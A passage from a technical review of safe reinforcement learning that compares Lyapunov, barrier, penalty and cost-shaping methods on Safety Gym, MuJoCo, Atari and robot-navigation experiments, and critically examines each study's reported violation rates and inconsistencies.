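| Task | Reward | Safety cost | Steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Running fast on two legs | 1 for each step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | Moving around a wide circle | 1 for each step outside a central strip | 65 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Collecting apples | 1 for each bomb | 15 | 4 or 2 |
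| Ant-Gather | Collecting apples on four legs | 1 for each bomb | Up to 500 | 10 or 5 |

Chow and colleagues combined each projection with two standard learning algorithms: DDPG, which reuses old data, and PPO, which relies on fresh data. In the gathering tasks, DDPG has the larger budget and PPO the smaller one. These budgets are not strict. Point-Gather has 8 bombs, so an agent with a budget of 4 may hit half of them. Ant-Gather also has 8, so a budget of 10 would have no effect unless the same bomb can count more than once.

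On average over ten runs, the Lyapunov agents quickly brought their safety cost below the budget and kept it there. The unconstrained agents exceeded the budget, and the Lagrangian agents' safety cost oscillated around it. Action projection often learned faster and with fewer violations than parameter projection. DDPG usually learned faster than PPO but controlled the safety cost less well, because it learned from old data collected by policies that behaved differently from the current one.

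On Point-Circle with DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned much more reward than the Lyapunov methods, though with more violations. With PPO on the same task, it matched them on both reward and violations. On the other three tasks, it either earned much less reward than one of the Lyapunov methods or exceeded the budget during training when the Lyapunov methods did not.

Chow and colleagues compared their methods with a modified version of CPO, built on PPO and without CPO's line search, the step that shrinks an update until it passes a test. This version is identical to their own parameter projection with PPO, so their claim that the Lyapunov methods beat CPO means only that action projection beat parameter projection.

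The researchers also tuned each algorithm separately, searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and reported the result with the best combination of reward and safety. The curves leave out the violations during that search, but a team that tuned a physical robot this way would have to deal with their consequences.

One of the settings was a safeguard that makes the agent stop pursuing reward when the current policy exceeds its budget, and only reduce its safety cost until it is safe again. Chow and colleagues added it because critic errors can produce an unsafe policy that the Lyapunov check cannot make safe again. They also suggest aiming for a smaller budget, such as 45 instead of 50. Neither version reports whether the safeguard was on in the best configurations, so the curves cannot show how much of the safety came from the Lyapunov check.

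The 2020 version makes more modest claims than the 2019 version. The 2019 abstract states that the agent interacts with its environment only through safe policies, which the 2020 abstract changes to "near-safe policies". The later version also states that the algorithms have no provable safety guarantee because they ignore the errors of the neural networks.

### Navigation in simulation and in an office

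The navigation task is closer to a practical application. A wheeled robot has to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away that it cannot see at the start. It has the goal's relative position and a laser scanner with a range of 5 metres, but no map. The safety cost measures the energy of collisions, so the robot may brush against a wall but not ram it. Training took place in a simulated office of 22 × 18 metres with noisy sensors and movements.

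Chow and colleagues report that all of the methods, including both projections, settled at a safety cost above the budget of 100. They blame errors in the neural networks and the randomness of the task, and suggest that the budget may have been too strict.

The proof covers random transitions, so randomness alone cannot be the reason. But the proof also assumes that the agent knows its state, and a robot that cannot see past the next corner does not. Two positions can produce the same laser readings but have very different risks, so a single check cannot be right for both.

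The auxiliary cost ε may also have contributed. The budget limits an undiscounted total over 100 steps, but the algorithm sets ε for a discounted total, which makes ε too large if γ is below 0.99. Neither version reports γ.

The explanation that the budget was too strict is hard to assess because the published numbers are inconsistent. The printed safety cost for each step close to an obstacle is the robot's speed divided by 100. At the top speed of 7 km/h, or 1.9 metres per second, the total is at most about 2 per episode, far below the budget of 100. Without the division, the maximum would be about 190, and a budget of 100 would let the robot drive next to obstacles at full speed for about half the episode.

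The Lyapunov agents reached the goal more often than the others before using up their collision allowance. They kept this advantage in a larger simulated building of 60 × 47 metres with goals up to 15 metres away, though every method succeeded less often as the distance grew.

Chow and colleagues then loaded the policy trained with action projection and DDPG onto a 150-kilogram Fetch robot and let it drive through an office. It made five repetitions of 12 trips, about 500 metres in total, through narrow corridors and around people. They report that it avoided obstacles and people robustly. When it found no clear path, it sometimes stopped instead of squeezing past. It also wobbled, unlike in the simulator, probably because its wheels slipped.

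The test was too small to estimate the probability of a collision precisely. Even if all 60 trips were free of collisions, the true rate could be almost 5% per trip (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, if the trips are independent). Chow and colleagues report no measured safety cost for the office and ran no other method there for comparison. The robot also did not learn during the test, so the experiment did not test safety during learning on hardware, although this is the main benefit the Lyapunov method is meant to provide.

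### A barrier that raises the price early

Both projections let the agent go right up to the limit of the check, where a small error in the critic is enough to cause a violation. Sikchi and colleagues proposed in 2021 to keep the agent at a distance. Their method, Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization (LBPO), uses the same constant ε = (1 − γ) × slack, but adds a penalty to the objective that grows without limit as the agent approaches the edge:

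−β log(ε − ΔD),

where ΔD is the extra safety cost compared with the baseline's action and β sets the degree of caution.

LBPO calculates each update from the slope of this penalty at the baseline, where ΔD = 0. The slope is β/ε, so the agent pays a price per unit of safety cost of

β / [(1 − γ) × slack].

With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.005, the value that worked on most tasks, the penalty weight on the cost is 0.025 when the slack is 20, 0.5 when it is 1, and 5 when it is 0.1. LBPO therefore works much like the Lagrangian method, except that its weight rises while there is still some budget left, rather than after the agent has exceeded it. A line search then shrinks the update until the new policy passes the Lyapunov check.

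The formula works only if the slack is positive. Sikchi and colleagues' results include unsafe policies, for which the logarithm is undefined, even though they argue that every update produces a safe policy and so the slack is always positive. The published algorithm does not specify how to handle unsafe policies. They also write that they ignore the barrier when β is below a threshold of 0.05, but they never used a β above 0.02. Taken literally, this rule would switch the barrier off in every run, so the threshold presumably applies to some other quantity.

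Sikchi and colleagues tested LBPO on the 12 tasks of Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which a robot moves to a series of goals or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. The safety cost budget was 25 per 1,000-step episode. All the constrained methods started from the same safe policy, obtained by first training an agent only to reduce its safety cost. Since no code was available for action projection, they wrote their own implementation.

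The table gives averages over the eight tasks with the two simpler robots, Point and Car. On the four tasks with the four-legged Doggo, no constrained method earned more than 8% of the unconstrained reward, so the very low violation rates there mostly come from robots that had not learned the task.

| Method | Unsafe policies during training | Final reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a constraint | 100% | 100% |
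| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 53% | 47% |
| CPO | 55% | 21% |
| Action projection | 49% | 30% |
| Recovery only | 68% | 45% |
| LBPO | 6% | 38% |

Each run updated the policy every 30 episodes, producing about 670 policies over 20 million steps. About 330 of these were unsafe with action projection, compared with fewer than 40 with LBPO.

Most of LBPO's violations came from one task, PointGoal2, where 34% of its policies were unsafe. Even agents trained only to reduce safety cost did not find a safe policy on this task, so LBPO had no baseline within the budget. On the other seven tasks, an average of less than 2% of its policies were unsafe.

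Action projection did have a safe baseline on those seven tasks, so other conditions must have failed. Its check uses a learned critic and a straight-line approximation. Imitation was also a problem, as in safe DQN. Each projection refers to the previous policy, which contains a projection of its own, so the agent would have to store every policy since the start. To avoid this, Sikchi and colleagues trained an ordinary network to copy the projected policy. The agent ran this copy, which the theorem does not cover, and they attribute its frequent violations to copying errors.

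A mismatch in discounting may have affected all the Lyapunov results. The theory bounds the discounted total cost, but the curves show the undiscounted total against the budget of 25, and the undiscounted total can be much larger over 1,000 steps.

The results call for the usual caution because the method's inventors ran the experiments. They averaged only three runs per task, chose β separately for each task from four values, and compared the method with their own version of action projection.

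### How much of the safety came from recovery

In the table's "Recovery only" method, the agent pursues only reward when its latest policy is safe and only reduces its safety cost when the policy is unsafe. The method has no Lyapunov function and no constraint on its updates. Sikchi and colleagues designed this simple method to test whether the safety of CPO and action projection comes from their constraints or from the safeguard, which switches between reward and safety cost in the same way. They found it competitive with both methods and concluded that the safeguard is enough to explain the performance of both. On many tasks, CPO and action projection also took recovery steps about as often as the simple method did.

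The averages support only part of this conclusion. With recovery alone, 68% of policies were unsafe, compared with 55% for CPO and 49% for action projection. The gap was sometimes large on individual tasks, such as CarPush2, where 79% of policies were unsafe with recovery alone and 23% with action projection. The constraints therefore seem to have prevented some violations. However, recovery alone earned more reward than either method, so one could also describe CPO and action projection as more cautious versions of it. In either case, the proof does not describe an agent that needs constant recovery, because in the proof every policy after a safe baseline is safe.

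A small experiment shows how critic errors lead to such violations. An agent starts at the centre of a plane and makes ten short, noisy moves. At each step, its reward and its safety cost both equal its distance from the centre, and the cost budget is 2. The best policy therefore uses the whole budget, and an agent that aims for it will exceed the budget whenever its critic slightly underestimates the cost. When Sikchi and colleagues gave the cost critic less data, violations rose quickly for CPO and action projection but much less for LBPO, which stops short of the limit and so gives up some reward.

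### Lyapunov methods in recent research

The difficulty with learned critics remains unsolved. Kushwaha and Biron's review, which covers work up to 2025, lists as the main open problem for Lyapunov methods whether Lyapunov functions remain valid when neural networks approximate them and when conditions differ from training. Since 2022, the most active research in their field has combined Lyapunov functions with barrier functions, which mark the edge of a safe region and are meant to keep the system inside it at all times. Many of these methods aim for stability and hard limits on the state instead of keeping an expected total within a budget.

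The review does not show how the auxiliary-cost method would rank today, because it excludes constrained learning methods that use neither a Lyapunov nor a barrier function, including most Lagrangian methods. The recent comparisons in the first section do not show this either, because they concern rules for adjusting the Lagrange multiplier. Parameter projection remains in use through CPO, whose worst-case bound Kwon and colleagues used in 2025.

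Newer methods have not made violations during training rare either. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 controller exceeded the budget for more than 40% of training, much like the multiplier and action projection in Safety Gym, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. LBPO's 6% is much lower, but its agents began with a safe policy.

Evidence from practical use is even scarcer. None of the experimental papers on the auxiliary-cost method discussed here reports data from a system in regular service, and their only test on hardware is the Fetch robot's 60 office trips. Kushwaha and Biron regard tasks with many variables and incomplete observations as the main barrier to scaling up, and the navigation robot, whose task had both, exceeded its budget in simulation.

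## Experiments with shaped costs and penalties

Shaping and penalties both change the signal an agent learns from, and the experiments test whether this change leads to better policies in a run of limited length. The five studies below counted violations, either by the final policy or throughout training, and none measured a proved bound.

### Adding the automaton state

Quint and colleagues give the agent the state of their constraint-tracking automaton as an extra input and also use that state to shape the cost. They tested the extra input without the cost shaping in 12 Safety Gym tasks. They trained two agents with PPO, a Lagrange multiplier and a budget of 25, and only one agent observed the automaton's state. In these tasks, that state is the strongest reading from the robot's hazard sensors, rounded to one of ten levels.

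The table averages the results over the 12 tasks, with unconstrained PPO counted as 1.

| Measure | Without automaton state | With automaton state | Tasks where it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at the end of training | 0.38 | 0.40 | 7 of 12 |
| Violations at the end of training | 0.28 | 0.14 | 9 of 12 |
| Cost over the whole of training | 0.26 | 0.13 | 11 of 12 |

The automaton state halved violations during training and at the end, with little change in average return. Results varied a lot between tasks. On Car-Push2, return rose from 0.03 to 0.26 and final violations fell slightly. On Car-Button2, final violations rose from 0.01 to 0.15.

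Quint and colleagues count 6 tasks on which the agent with the automaton state was at least as good on both return and cost. That count matches the results when cost is measured over all of training, but the number is 4 when it is measured by final violations. Since all the figures are relative to unconstrained PPO, they don't show whether either agent met the budget of 25.

Both agents already had the hazard sensors, so the automaton added no information on these tasks. The benefit probably came from presenting the distance to the nearest hazard in a form the network could use more easily.

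### Shaping the cost

To test the shaped cost, Quint and colleagues trained Safety Gym agents with a range of fixed penalty weights and plotted return against cost. The automaton state gave a better trade-off at every weight. The shaped cost raised return at a given cost only at small penalty weights, where return and cost were both high. They did not report the size of this gain in numbers.

Their results on Atari video games reflect several changes combined. The researchers trained deep Q-network agents for 10 million steps at five penalty weights from 0 to 0.01, then counted the trained agents' violations over 100,000 steps. In Breakout, violations of a rule against moving in the same direction four times in a row fell from 13.6 to 0.45 per 100 steps, and the score rose from 272 to 297. In Seaquest, violations of a rule against moving back and forth fell from 1.61 to 0.08, but the score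 also fell, from 2,250 to 1,609.

Each game has the same baseline score for every rule, so the baseline agent apparently learned without any penalty. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the shaped cost from the effects of the penalty or the automaton state. The researchers also chose the best settings for each rule after seeing the results. The settings with the fewest violations used the shaped cost for only three of the eight combinations of game and rule, and the settings with the highest scores also used it for three, fewer than expected if the shaped cost reliably helped.

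Blocking prohibited moves sometimes worked better than penalising them. In Seaquest, blocking ended back-and-forth movement and gave a score of 2,285. In Breakout, a rule that keeps the paddle within 10 pixels of the ball was too strict, and blocking reduced the score to 218.

The MuJoCo tests varied the penalty weight much more widely. Every penalised agent had both the automaton state and the shaped cost. The table gives reward and violations per episode for two robots. Half Cheetah, a running robot, should not jerk its joints back and forth, and Reacher, a robot arm, should not use too much force.

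| Penalty weight | Half Cheetah reward | Half Cheetah violations | Reacher reward | Reacher violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,555 | 82.8 | −6.55 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 1,459 | 80.6 | −6.28 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 2,055 | 73.1 | −6.55 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2,524 | 62.3 | −5.28 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,495 | 43.3 | −8.36 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 639 | 16.7 | −13.44 | 0 |

At a weight of 0, the agent observes the automaton state but receives no penalty, so comparing the first two rows shows the effect of observing the state alone. Observing it made little difference here, unlike in Safety Gym. A moderate penalty increased the running robot's reward by 62%, presumably because jerking less also helps it run.

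The arm had no violations at a penalty weight of 10 but lost reward at 100 and 1,000, although in Massiani and colleagues' theory, raising a penalty that already makes the agent safe does no harm. The shaped cost may be part of the reason, because the weight also multiplies the change in potential at every step, even when the agent is safe and avoids the penalty itself. With β = 1 and a weight of 1,000, a change of 0.01 in the potential shifts the reward by 10, which is more than the arm loses in a whole episode at the best setting. These shifts cancel over an episode, but the agent has to learn from them one at a time.

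### A learned penalty where failure ends the episode

Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured how penalty size affects learning time in their 2023 version of *ROSARL*. An agent had to cross a small grid to a goal worth 1 while avoiding a square of lava that ended the episode. It lost 0.1 per step, and on 25% of steps a random action replaced the one it chose. The agent trained for 10,000 episodes with Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state. The results are averages over 70 runs.

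Fixed penalties ranged from 0 to 5. With small penalties, the agent's final policy often led it into the lava, and with large ones, the agent took longer to learn. The learned penalty gave a good balance between failure rate and learning time. The paper plots these results on normalised scales and doesn't state the failure rates. When actions never slipped, a fairly small learned penalty was enough to keep failures low. With more slipping, the learned penalty grew, but the failure rate also rose because the agent starts next to the lava.

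The learned penalty is the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values, and it does not account for controllability. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that in random environments the penalty will still rise each time the agent fails by accident.

That rise may stop too early. In the four-state chain from the section on penalties, with p = 1/4, the safer action becomes the better one only when the penalty exceeds 7/3. The highest value in the chain is 0, so the next penalty is the size of the start state's value. While the penalty w is below 7/3, the agent prefers the riskier action, and the next penalty is

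¼ × 7/3 + ¾w.

The penalty starts at 1 and rises to 1.33, 1.58 and 1.77, closing a quarter of the remaining gap to 7/3 each time. It never passes 7/3, so an agent with exact values would always choose the riskier action. An agent that estimates its values may do better by accident, because the rule uses the lowest value ever estimated and an error can push the penalty past the threshold. Positive rewards also help because they raise the highest value, which raises the penalty.

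The larger test used PointGoal1-Hard, a version of a Safety Gym task in which touching a hazard ends the episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits the size of each policy update, and compared it with plain TRPO, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO over ten runs. The learned penalty greatly reduced both the final failure rate and the total number of failures during training, but the agent earned less reward than the other three, whose failure rates stayed high. Their short episodes suggest that they collected reward quickly on risky routes.

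This set-up puts the constrained methods at a disadvantage. An episode ends at its first collision, so its total cost can't come near Safety Gym's usual budget of 25, and that budget would have no effect. The researchers used a budget of 0 for the main comparison because it worked best of those they tried, but constrained methods tend to struggle with a limit of zero, as *SB-TRPO* also reported. A budget of 0.05 would have made the comparison more informative. The expected cost here is the probability of failure, so that budget would have required a failure rate of at most 5%.

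In the original task, which the theorem doesn't cover, a collision doesn't end the episode, and the agent receives the penalty at every step it spends in a hazard. This agent had fewer violations during training than the constrained agents but struggled to earn reward. In a simpler task with one large hazard, adding random actions barely changed the failure rate or the return over five runs.

### Violations during training with a learned model

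Thomas and colleagues measured safety throughout training. Four simulated robots earned reward for moving forward, and an episode ended if the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground. The researchers removed the usual bonus for staying upright from three of the tasks because it would have rewarded safety indirectly.

The agent learns a model of the robot's movements and trains on 10-step sequences simulated by that model. After each episode, it recalculates the penalty from the time-to-failure formula, using the lowest and highest rewards observed so far. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier threshold of 0.11 per step equals a single penalty of about 11. A safe agent can earn up to 100 in discounted reward, so the penalty stays on the same scale as the task's rewards.

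Thomas and colleagues plotted return against cumulative violations over five runs per task. They report that their method achieved rewards comparable to those of several model-free safe learning methods, with far fewer violations. The comparison included methods that use Lagrange multipliers and one with a separate recovery policy.

The penalty doesn't account for all of this difference, because an agent that practises in a model needs fewer real steps to learn and so has fewer chances to fall. Violations also occurred during training, although the theorem would require none, because the agent collects its first data with random actions, before it has a model that could predict a fall.

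### Five penalty sizes with identical results

In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) argue that linear penalties can fail no matter how large they are. They simulated tutoring software that chooses a student's next exercise and earns reward for engagement. The simulation has three safety costs, for too little progress, too little challenge, and engagement without learning. The penalised agent subtracts half of the first cost and all of the third from its reward. MC-CPO instead uses a Lagrange multiplier for each cost and blocks each topic until the student has mastered its prerequisites.

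The main results are the costs of the final policies, averaged over ten runs. With 15 topics, the agents had the following totals:

| Agent | Engagement | Too little progress | Too little challenge | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 34.64 | 0.917 | 19.02 | 27.14 |
| Fixed penalty | 34.64 | 0.917 | 19.02 | 27.14 |
| MC-CPO | 32.73 | 0.871 | 9.69 | 23.14 |

In experiments with 25 topics, Olukola and Rahimi tried penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 5. All five gave a return of 34.79, the same as with no penalty, and no run met the budgets. MC-CPO met all three budgets in 8 of 10 runs. They conclude that additive penalties may be structurally ineffective when students learn slowly.

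Their own numbers point to a different explanation. If the returns and costs use the same discounting, the unpenalised policy scores

34.64 − 0.5 × 0.917 − 27.14 = 7.04

on the penalised objective with 15 topics, while MC-CPO's policy scores 9.15. The penalised agent therefore had a reason to move towards MC-CPO's policy and didn't. This is a failure of training, and it doesn't show that the penalty had the wrong optimum. Identical results across a hundredfold range of weights also suggest that the penalty never affected learning, although Olukola and Rahimi say they checked that it was active.

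They explain the result by saying that the shaping term is proportional to the student's gain in mastery, which is close to zero at each step. But that describes a bonus for learning. The term they define elsewhere penalizes engagement without learning, and it is largest when students learn nothing.

Olukola and Rahimi's smallest test would have been a fair trial of a penalty. The agent chooses between an action with reward 1 and cost 1 and a safe action with reward 0.6, so any penalty above 0.4 makes the safe action better. They list the penalised learner among the methods for this test but leave it out of the results tables.

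The paper has other inconsistencies. The simulated budgets were reportedly 1.02 times the unconstrained agent's costs, so that agent should have met them. In two more simulators, built from real student records, the fixed penalty again changed nothing. One of these has only 14 topics, yet its baseline results match those of the 15-topic simulation almost digit for digit. The study is therefore weak evidence against penalties in general. MC-CPO did reduce the costs, but its two parts weren't tested separately, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from the multipliers and how much from blocking topics.

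### Two potentials with opposite effects

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares two potentials on the same task. A robot moves on a 15 × 15 grid for 250 steps and earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches a coloured square. On 10% of steps, a random action replaces the one it chose. If the robot enters a certain kind of square, it must stay there for one more step. An automaton tracks this rule, as in the work of Quint and colleagues.

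They shaped the cost for two learners. RECREG has one policy for the task and a backup policy that minimises the probability of a violation and takes over when the task policy proposes an action that is too risky. The other learner is ordinary Q-learning with a fixed penalty of 10 per violation. Without shaping, both did reasonably well in the main experiments, which measured safety over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs:

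| Learner | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no penalty | 32.7 | 0% |
| Q-learning, fixed penalty | 22.7 | 94.9% |
| RECREG without a known model | 22.0 | 97.8% |

The paper lists the target as 99% with the results but as 97.5% in the task description. RECREG meets only the lower target, and the fixed penalty meets neither. In four of the nine tasks in the main experiments, the fixed penalty reached the target listed with the results. Its weight was 10 in eight of the nine tasks and 100 in the other.

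The first potential, called automated shaping, calculates a value for each automaton state, with higher values for states closer to a violation. It made RECREG's learning less stable and its final policy worse. Its effect was much stronger with the fixed penalty, where the agent ended with the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

The second potential is the number of steps on the shortest path back to the automaton's starting state. With this cycle-based shaping, RECREG was more stable and reached the best policy. The shaping also improved safety and reward for the agent with the fixed penalty. Goodall and Belardinelli report these comparisons as learning curves on a single task, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

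Both learners also converged slowly without counterfactual experience, a technique in which the agent reuses each recorded move to calculate what would have happened from every other automaton state. Like the automaton state in Safety Gym, this technique helps the agent learn the rule without changing the cost.

### Why an unchanged optimum can lead to a different policy

By the shaping theorem, neither potential should change the best policy. One possible explanation is that the experiments didn't meet the theorem's conditions. RECREG's backup policy counts a late violation as much as an early one, but the shaping term discounts by γ. With γ = 0.99, spending 200 steps at a potential of 0.5 lowers the total cost by as much as one violation raises it, so the agent can reduce its total cost by staying close to a violation. The same kind of mismatch in discounting can also leave violations uncounted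 in a budget.

In cycle-based shaping, Goodall and Belardinelli give violating states an infinite potential because no path leads from a violation back to the start. A program has to replace this with a finite number, which is added to the cost when a violation occurs. Unless later steps subtract it, the number acts as an additional penalty. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this heavier penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover.

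Even when every condition holds, shaping can change what an agent learns in a limited time. The Q-learning rule with a shaped reward and step size η is

Q̃(x,a) ← Q̃(x,a) + η [ r + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) + γ max_a′ Q̃(x′,a′) − Q̃(x,a) ].

If we define Q(x,a) = Q̃(x,a) + Φ(x), the potentials disappear:

Q(x,a) ← Q(x,a) + η [ r + γ max_a′ Q(x′,a′) − Q(x,a) ].

This is the ordinary rule without shaping, except that Q starts at Φ(x) if Q̃ starts at zero. The potential is the same for every action in a state, so both versions rank the actions identically. Shaping is therefore equivalent to giving the agent different initial values. These values stop mattering after enough visits to every state, but a finite run may end before then.

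When the agent subtracts λ times a shaped cost from its reward, the initial value is −λβΦ(x). Suppose a state near a hazard has a potential of 0.5 and a true value of 1, because the agent can safely collect a reward there and finish. Let β = 1 and η = 0.1. With λ = 1, the estimate starts at −0.5 and becomes positive after 4 visits. With λ = 10, it starts at −5 and takes 18 visits to become positive. Until then, an agent with a safe alternative worth 0 will go there only when it explores at random, so it may never learn that the state is worth visiting.

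This could explain why the shaped cost helped in Safety Gym only at small penalty weights, and why the agent with a fixed penalty of 10 earned nothing under automated shaping. The equivalence is exact only if the agent stores a separate value for each state and action and the potential stays fixed. In a neural network, changing the estimate for one state also changes others, and Quint and colleagues update their potential between episodes, so the equivalence can only partly explain their results.
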